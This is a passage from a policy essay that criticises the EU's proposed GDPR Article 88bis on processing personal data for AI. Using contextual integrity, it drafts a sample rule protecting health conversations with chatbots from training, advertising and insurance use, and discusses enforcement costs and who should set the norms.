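Article 88bis describes an information flow but omits most of its parameters. It identifies the recipient as anyone who develops or operates AI but, apart from the limit on sensitive data, doesn't specify who sends the information, what it is about or on what terms they first shared it. It initially treats a politician's speech, a kidney patient's forum post and a brother's email to his sister alike. Any distinction between them must be made later, in an assessment that the company writes.

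The article also treats AI as a context, but "developing and operating AI" is something people do in hospitals, banks and schools, which each have their own norms. Mussgnug criticised writers on AI ethics for treating AI this way, and the article would make the same assumption part of the EU's main privacy law.

Latvia made a related complaint in March, warning in its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that special provisions for one technology would undermine the law's neutrality. A critic who favors contextual integrity would agree that this is a defect but want a different remedy, because a technology-neutral law can also ignore context. Deleting the article would only have restored the old balancing test with all its gaps.

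The most contextual argument in the debate came from teachers, who reasoned from the purposes of the schools they work in. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, describes what pupils, parents and teachers share with schools and why. They expect the school to use the information for education. If a company that supplies school software trains AI on it, families may lose confidence in how schools handle information, and the statement calls trust "a precondition for learning". Some of its detail is out of date because the unions were criticising the leaked September text, which had no right to object. Its main point still applies to the October version because the article does not distinguish between a pupil's record and a news story.

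### A sample rule for health conversations

A legislator who accepted the contextual case could write something much narrower than Article 88bis. A rule for conversations like the woman's might read:

1. This rule covers anything a person tells an AI chatbot about the health of an identifiable person, herself included, in order to get information, advice or support.
2. The provider may use it to answer her, and may keep it for later answers if she asks.
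3. The provider may pass it only to a recipient she chooses, to emergency services if someone's life is in danger, to staff or contractors who need it to deal with a security fault or suspected abuse and who owe her secrecy, or to a public authority with a court order.
4. The provider must not use it to select advertising, to train a general-purpose model, or to assess anybody for insurance, credit or work. Her agreement does not lift these bans.
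5. The provider may train a model that serves only health care if she has specifically agreed, if it has removed whatever identifies her or anyone else, and if a review board appointed by the regulator has approved the plan. Refusing must cost her nothing.
6. If the provider cannot tell whether this rule covers a conversation, it must leave the conversation out of training.
7. Anyone who acquires the provider or the data takes on the same duties.
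8. The regulator must review the rule every three years. It may permit general training on conversations without identifying details if published trials show that the removal works and that people who know about the training confide as much as before.

The first paragraph defines the context by what the person is doing, so the provider can't avoid the rule by calling its product entertainment or redefining its health section. The definition doesn't cover a novelist writing about a fictional drinker or a student writing an essay on depression. The fourth paragraph covers the provider's own model training, which the Utah law leaves out.

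The rule answers several questions that consent either leaves open or answers badly.

| Question | If the woman's consent decides | Under the sample rule |
|---|---|---|
| May the provider train its next general model on the conversation? | Yes, if she clicked "accept" | No |
| Who decides about her brother's drinking? | In practice, she does | The rule does, and it protects him as it protects her |
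| May a contractor read the conversation to improve the chatbot's style? | Yes, if her agreement covers improving the service | No |
| May the provider charge her to keep it out of training? | Perhaps, if a regulator thinks she had a free choice | No |
| What happens when the provider changes its terms? | She has to notice and decide again | The limits stay where they were |

The rule still relies partly on consent, which is one of three conditions in the fifth paragraph. The third paragraph also lets her send the conversation to anyone she likes.

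The rule is paternalistic. Someone who has recovered from depression might want every chatbot to learn from her experience, but under the fourth paragraph she could not give it to a general model. A legislator who found this too strict could allow donations, provided that the company asked for them separately from the ordinary settings and removed everyone else's details. General chatbots might also give worse health advice because they lack real examples. That could do serious harm, since hundreds of millions of people ask them about health, and it is the reason for the trials in the eighth paragraph.

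### Certainty and the cost of enforcement

Critics of contextual law usually object that nobody can know in advance what it forbids. This is a fair objection to a general duty to respect context, because a company would learn what the duty meant from lawsuits, and the side with better experts might win too many of them. The objection applies less to a rule like the sample, where the legislator has already done the contextual reasoning and given the company a list. A provider could learn more from reading the rule than from Article 6(4) or the balancing test.

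It is still unclear which conversations the rule covers. If the woman asks for birthday present ideas and mentions that her brother is trying not to drink, the rule applies because she has disclosed something about his health to get advice, but an automatic filter could easily miss it. The sixth paragraph puts the burden of doubtful cases on the provider, which gives it a reason to build better filters or to offer a separate health product where the rule clearly applies.

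A general duty would cost much more to enforce than notice-and-consent, because officials would have to investigate the social context in every case. The cost of enforcing the sample rule would fall somewhere between the two. Inspectors would need access to training records and some way to test the filter. Testing it by reading real conversations would create another flow that users didn't expect. Inspectors could instead open test accounts, write invented conversations about illness, and check whether any turned up in the training set. This would catch careless providers at a modest cost. A provider that recognised the test accounts could still cheat, so the regulator would need heavy fines and protection for employees who reported the cheating.

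Regulating by sector also requires many rules. Health conversations would need one, and legal advice, debt and education probably would too. A legislature that moved as slowly on each as the EU is moving on the Omnibus could not realistically cover them all. It would make more sense to write a few rules for the contexts where people have most to lose, and to apply a compatibility test to the rest, with an explicit presumption against changes of context.

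### Who declares the norms, and for whom

Someone has to decide what the norm is in each context, such as confidentiality for health conversations, and every candidate has a drawback. Legislators are accountable to voters but know little about most contexts. Professional bodies know their own context well but may protect their members. Judges see only one dispute at a time. Regulators can commission surveys, but a survey of chatbot users measures opinions, some of which the companies have shaped.

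A sensible procedure would have the regulator gather and publish the evidence, including professional codes and vignette surveys, and hear from people who use the service and people who appear in it without using it. The legislature would then decide, so that voters could hold its members responsible. Some disagreements might never be resolved. In debt advice, lenders and borrowers might never agree on the norm, and the legislature would be choosing a side. It already does so when it writes ordinary privacy law, though usually without saying what it thinks the activity is for.

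The failed American talks on facial recognition show the risk of leaving interested parties to write the norms. Companies could afford to attend every meeting, and they had no reason to agree to anything stricter than existing law. After the campaigners left, any code the talks produced would have been an industry code issued under the government's name.

Industry can also influence norms that are written into a statute. The AI article in the Omnibus was dropped, brought back as a recital, and then restored as an article within a year, while companies and their advisers argued for it in public and presumably in private. But a specific rule makes the lobbying easier to see. To weaken the sample rule, a company would have to ask legislators to delete the word "advertising" or "insurance", and reporters could ask the legislators why they agreed. Under a general duty, the same company could get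 a similar result through a paragraph of guidance that few people read.

The fifth paragraph is the part of the sample rule most open to abuse. A company could describe many products as health care, from sleep trackers to companion apps, and the review board would have to reject most of them. Members who hoped for jobs or research money from the industry might find that hard, which is why the regulator appoints the board. If the regulator depends on the companies' goodwill, the exception could come to cover most of what the fourth paragraph forbids.
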